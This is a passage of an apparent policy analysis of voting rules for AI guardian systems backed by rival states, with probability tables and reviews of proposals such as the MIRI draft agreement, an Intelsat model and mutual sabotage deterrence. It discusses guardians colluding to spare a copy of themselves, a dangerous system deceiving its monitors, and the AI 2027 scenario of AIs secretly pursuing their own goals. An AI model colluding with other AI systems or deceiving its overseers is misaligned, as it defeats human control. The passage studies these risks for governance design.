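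4. The organisers repeat each case with a different laboratory as the owner, with the records in English and in Mandarin, and under both a unanimity rule and a two-out-of-three rule.

The teams need a reason to misuse their votes. Suppose a team earns $3 whenever its own laboratory's system keeps running, but each of the three teams loses $2 if that system is dangerous and keeps running. A team that blocks a justified cut-off of its own laboratory's system gains $1, while the three teams together lose $3.

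The main result would be each guardian's partiality towards its backer. If State B's guardian voted to cut off 90% of dangerous systems in foreign laboratories but only 60% of those at home, the gap would be 30 points. Part of that gap might have an innocent cause, such as unclear records from State B's laboratory. If the other two guardians showed a gap of 5 points between the same two groups of cases, subtracting it would leave a partiality of 25 points for State B's guardian. Finke and Casper used the same logic to separate the effect of a model's loyalty from the effect of a scandal's seriousness.

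A test would need about 200 separate cases in each group to distinguish a cut-off rate of 90% from one of 80%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running one case 200 times would show only how the guardian handles that case.

The organisers could test for collusion by making the dangerous system a copy of one of the guardians and running the votes with and without messages between the guardians. If the guardians spare the copy only when they can communicate, they are probably coordinating. If they spare it either way, a shared bias is more likely, although they might also coordinate without messages by predicting one another's votes.

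The organisers should also let the teams rewrite their guardians' instructions between rounds. A guardian might vote fairly at first, then become partial after its team loses money on a justified cut-off and changes its instructions. Testing the model alone, before its backer had anything to lose, would miss this.

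## Voting rules and defaults for AI guardians with rival backers

Until someone runs such an experiment, arithmetic can show how much the voting rule matters. Suppose State A, State B and the firm each back a guardian that recognises a real threat 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless system for a threat 5% of the time. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so one guardian's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

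### What the voting rule changes

If a cut-off needs all three votes, the guardians stop a real threat with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. If two votes are enough, they also stop it when exactly one guardian misses it, which adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 24.3 percentage points, for a total of 97.2%. If one vote is enough, they fail to stop it only when all three miss it, which happens once in a thousand times. The same calculations with 5% in place of 90% give the false alarm rates.

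| Votes needed for a cut-off | Real threats stopped | Harmless systems cut off | Threats from State B stopped if its guardian always shields it | Harmless systems in State B cut off if State A's guardian always votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 81% | 9.75% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 14.3% | 99% | 100% |

If the guardians are honest, requiring two of three votes looks like a sensible compromise. Requiring unanimity would catch only 72.9% of threats in a single vote, but the guardians can vote again, and three votes would catch 98% if each drew on fresh evidence. However, under unanimity, a guardian that always shields its backer can block action against that backer in every vote.

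The last column shows why State B would demand a veto anyway. Under the two-of-three rule, one hostile guardian raises the rate of false alarms against State B from 0.7% to 9.75%, because a mistake by either of the others is then enough to trigger one. If State A also pressured the firm's guardian, that guardian and the hostile one would have a majority and could cut off anything in State B. A veto would completely protect all of State B's systems from being cut off, including the dangerous ones.

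If State A's guardian always votes to cut off State B's systems and State B's guardian always votes against it, the firm's guardian decides every case. Three guardians then do no better than the firm's guardian alone, and the firm has to obey State A's laws.

Real threats will probably be rare. If 10 of 1,000 cases are real threats, honest guardians under the two-of-three rule would stop nearly all 10, along with about 7 harmless systems. Requiring unanimity would stop about 7 of the threats and almost no harmless systems. Letting any one guardian act would stop all 10 threats and 141 harmless systems.

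On these numbers, requiring two of three guardians to agree does less damage than requiring unanimity if missing a threat is at least three times as bad as a needless cut-off. Letting any one guardian act alone does less damage still only if missing a threat is about 500 times as bad. Backers would accept that ratio if they thought a missed threat could end in human extinction, but not if they expected a few damaged servers, so those who argue about voting rules may actually disagree about how bad a missed threat would be.

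*Lit review of some international organisations* notes that technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, partly because their limited scope made states willing to give up their vetoes. A majority of guardians might therefore get the power to pause a single data centre long before it got power over a whole industry.

### When guardians make the same mistakes

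The assumption that the guardians err independently is generous. The twelve models that researchers compared with UN human rights panels made many of the same errors, although they came from different makers. Suppose each guardian is as accurate as before, but in half of all cases the three reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and in the other half they err independently.

| Votes needed | Threats stopped: independent errors | Threats stopped: half shared | False alarms: independent errors | False alarms: half shared |
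|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 81.5% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 93.6% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 95.0% | 14.3% | 9.6% |

The voting rules perform more alike when the guardians share errors. Compared with independent errors, unanimity catches more threats but loses most of its protection against false alarms, which rise from one harmless system in 8,000 to one in 40. The two-of-three rule misses more than twice as many threats. If the guardians always agreed, every rule would catch 90% of threats and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless systems, the same as a single guardian.

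An average also hides the worst case, in which a dangerous system learns to deceive one guardian and can then deceive the others in the same way. Giving the guardians different evidence may help more than buying them from different companies. For example, one could watch network traffic while another tracks a data centre's electricity use.

### Excluding the interested backer

The rules could bar State B's guardian from voting on State B's own systems. If the other two guardians then had to agree, they would stop 81% of the threats from State B, whereas under unanimity a State B guardian that always voted no would block them from stopping any. Exclusion adds nothing to a two-of-three rule, because a guardian that always votes no has the same effect as an absent one. If State B's guardian is honest, excluding it does harm, because its vote under that rule would have raised the share of threats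 stopped to 97.2%. Exclusion is therefore useful mainly when the backers have insisted on unanimity.

The Charter's obligatory abstention fell out of use largely because the permanent members decided for themselves when it applied. Backers could adopt a more mechanical rule that bars a guardian from voting on any data centre that its backer owns or that is on its backer's territory. State B could still get round this by having a friendly company rent computers abroad.

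Allies of the excluded party are a bigger difficulty. If the dangerous system belongs to the firm, State A has an interest in it too. Excluding only the firm's guardian from the vote lets State A shield the firm with its own guardian's veto, much as the United States has shielded Israel. Excluding both guardians leaves State B's guardian to decide alone, which State A would never accept.

### Making safety the default

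The backers could also reverse the question, as the snapback did with sanctions on Iran, and have the guardians vote on whether a system may keep running. Each large AI system would need a permit that expires every month unless the guardians renew it. If renewal needs all three votes, any one guardian can stop a system, so this gives the same results as the "any one" rule, including its 14.3% false alarm rate. State A could shut down State B's whole industry by voting no, so State B would have no reason to agree to this reverse veto.

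If renewal needs two votes of three, the default matters only when a guardian is missing, as when State B switches its guardian off. If systems keep running by default, the other two guardians must both vote to stop a system, and they stop 81% of threats. If systems stop by default, both must vote to keep a system running, so they stop 99% of threats, along with 9.75% of harmless systems. Under this second default, State B loses by switching its guardian off, but State A gains a reason to disable State B's guardian.

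A default that works by itself would avoid some of the trouble over Iran, where restored sanctions still depended on experts whom Russia and China could block. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build limits into the hardware. Chips could carry a cap on computing or need a licence to work, and large clusters could shut down automatically when they passed a threshold. The paper also proposes a chip registry and export controls, because hardware limits fail if someone can get chips without them.

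They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy. State B could obstruct the scheme by making chips without the limits or hiding older chips. Whoever issued the licences would also hold great power, so the backers would have to agree on the issuer.

### Monitoring that a backer cannot end

Vetoes on renewal shut down the Security Council's monitoring bodies for Syria and North Korea. To avoid this, the access agreement between the guardians should have no end date, and all three backers should have to agree to end it.

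An agreement can stay in force after inspections stop, though. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened with New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance.

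State B could do the same without changing the voting rule. If it withheld enough records to cut each of the other two guardians' detection rates from 90% to 50%, the chance that both recognised a threat would fall from 81% to 25%.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspections of whole laboratories, which the United States could offer China on a reciprocal basis. Each side would then have a reason to keep admitting inspectors, because expelling them would mean losing its own inspections of the other. That reason is weakest for a state with something serious to hide. Satellites and other intelligence sources are harder to obstruct because they need no permission, but they reveal more about where a data centre is than about what runs inside it.

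### Appeal to a wider body

When State B's guardian blocks a cut-off, the other guardians could appeal to five more, backed by states with no large AI laboratories. If these five were as accurate as the first three and made independent errors, a majority vote among them would stop 99.1% of threats and 0.1% of harmless systems. Even if one of the five always protected State B, the other four would stop 94.8% of State B's threats.

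Those figures are too optimistic to rely on. Five small states would probably rent their guardians from the same few companies, and State B could threaten their trade. The larger problem, which also limits Uniting for Peace, is that State B's laboratory could ignore the appeal, as the Soviet Union ignored the General Assembly over Hungary.

The appeal body would need control of something the laboratory depends on. It might hold part of the key to the chips' licences, or its members might host the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions hosting data centres abroad as a way to discourage states from leaving an AI agreement, since the host country could seize or destroy the equipment, but does not include it in its own draft agreement. State B could still refuse to move its computers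 abroad, and it is hard to see why it would agree.

### Acting first and reviewing later

Speed and caution conflict less if one guardian can act alone for a short time. Suppose any guardian can shut a system off for 72 hours, after which the system restarts unless two of the three guardians vote to keep it off. In the 1,000 cases above, the guardians would catch practically all 10 threats immediately. They would also interrupt 141 harmless systems, but only about 7 of those would stay off after the vote.

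The stop has to expire. Otherwise, a single backer might be able to keep it in force by vetoing any decision to end it (a "reverse veto"), as the Western powers could over Libya. But if an extension needs unanimity, State B can refuse to extend the stop and wait three days for it to end.

A hostile guardian could also interrupt the same laboratory repeatedly. The backers could limit each guardian to a few emergency stops a year, or make its backer pay for stops that turn out to be unfounded. Review is more useful after a cut-off than after a bombing, which cannot be undone, because a laboratory can usually restart its computers. But three days without the software that runs a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

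### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably wipe out humanity if built with present methods. Their draft agreement would ban using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train any AI model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many to train.

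Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country could therefore veto a risky run, and the default is safe because a run without both approvals would not go ahead. If the inspectors were as accurate as the guardians in the example, together they would block 99% of dangerous runs and 9.75% of harmless ones.

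Protective action, however, requires consensus. An Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, must agree on every proactive decision, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, also needs consensus, and the draft makes no exception when the site belongs to a member. China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and it would also have a say in choosing the inspectors.

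Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. In a council of two, nobody could vote to stop an inspection under that rule. Adopting the rule would strengthen the draft, but rules alone may not be enough, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

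In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the technical body immediately tighten the limits on training, computer clusters and research, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless both members approve them. A deadlock therefore restores the looser limits. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year, so an unchanged limit allows increasingly capable systems. The draft restricts research partly to slow these improvements. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls by consensus, where Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists.

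As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, much as a permanent member can veto a resolution condemning its own war.

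Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that fewer members can adapt it faster. Their draft also lets each country check on the other with its own intelligence services, and requires the technical body to share everything it learns with both. This may be the draft's best protection against deadlock, because neither country needs the other's vote to look for violations. Another version of the draft, in *Article IX*, would place auditors from a central agency inside high-risk organisations, instead of the American and Chinese auditors in the 2025 paper. Rivals might find the agency's auditors easier to admit, but they would have to agree on who ran the agency.

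The paper concedes that governments currently lack the will to sign such an agreement. It also accepts that the plan would give up useful AI, risk exposing secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

### Weighted votes on the Intelsat model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a model for governing AGI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite communications network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans.

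After 60 days without agreement, some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, needed only 8.5% beyond the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it forever. The Security Council has no such falling threshold. Guardians could adopt one by requiring three votes for a cut-off in the first hour and two after that, which would give State B time to present its evidence but no lasting veto. At Intelsat, however, only the share of votes needed from the allies fell, and the United States kept its veto.

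Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy an AI model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one.

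The draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for the founders' agreement. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If they bought all of the 23% set aside for new members, and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%. Without that requirement, this would be enough for it to take every major decision by itself. The omission looks like an oversight, and the proposal is described in its own text as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

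The founders would have a stronger check outside the voting. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking the project over. If any one leader could use a switch alone, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm about a harmless system, someone would shut it down 37% of the time. Half the computing would be on American soil, where the American government could try to disable the switches first. The model itself would also be encrypted and split among the founders, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

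Forethought expects an AGI project modelled on Intelsat to be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council than one led by the UN. The project would achieve this mostly by excluding China, the rival most likely to disagree, from its founding members. China could join later, but Forethought accepts that its absence could lead to a race or a conflict. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it expected to be outvoted, and China would have the same objection here. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also raises concerns about slow bureaucracy and the concentration of power. A reader of the forum version objected that a project shared by several countries could hardly keep its technology from spreading.

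### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a world with no joint decisions. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states hold back from building superintelligence because they expect their rivals to wreck the attempt. A rival could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally attack the data centres physically.

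Each state decides for itself when to act, so this is an armed version of the "any one" rule. If three states each had an independent 5% chance of misjudging a harmless project, there would be a 14.3% chance that at least one saw a reason to attack it. Fear of retaliation would prevent some mistaken attacks and some justified ones. No state has a veto, but a state can obstruct its rivals by making its data centres very hard to sabotage.

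*Against racing to AGI* (2025) centres its criticism on that possibility. The paper agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But if better security and surveillance made sabotage and cyberattacks impractical, only the threat of missiles would be left, which it calls "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply to a different charge, that they are calling for attacks on other countries. They say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, as others analysed nuclear deterrence. This reply is only partly convincing, because they also suggest how to build a stable system out of such threats.

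Deterrence could also help bring about an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the superpowers accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would be.

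*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes combining the two approaches. An international organisation would gather most advanced computing in a few secure sites and could cut off access to it. States would keep a collective off-switch and could intervene alone in extreme cases, partly as a safeguard against the organisation itself. A state acting alone would still have to judge whether the case was extreme, as NATO did over Kosovo.

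### A treaty enforced by a jointly built AI

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines replacing the rivals' AI systems with a single shared one. In the ending where the race continues, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal for their governments. Both countries then hand power to a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the treaty. But the older systems have secretly been pursuing their own goals and design Consensus-1 to serve those goals, and it eventually wipes out humanity.

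The two governments have to agree only once, when they adopt the design. After that, neither can block enforcement, which prevents deadlock, but neither can correct a mistake either. Their initial agreement offers little protection because both rely on advice from colluding AI systems. In terms of the voting example, the guardians' errors are perfectly correlated, so a second vote catches no additional errors.

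The scenario is offered as a prediction, not a recommendation, and it is not evidence that events would go this way. It also has one company dominating AI in the United States. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks the story with two competitors only a month behind the leader, which is closer to the situation of guardians with several backers.

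Kokotajlo's team has since published its preferred outcome. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would make a verified deal to prevent runaway AI development, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a slowdown of this kind in which several companies in several countries continue to develop AI gradually. The countries would still need a rule for cases where one country's inspectors call a system dangerous and another's call it safe.
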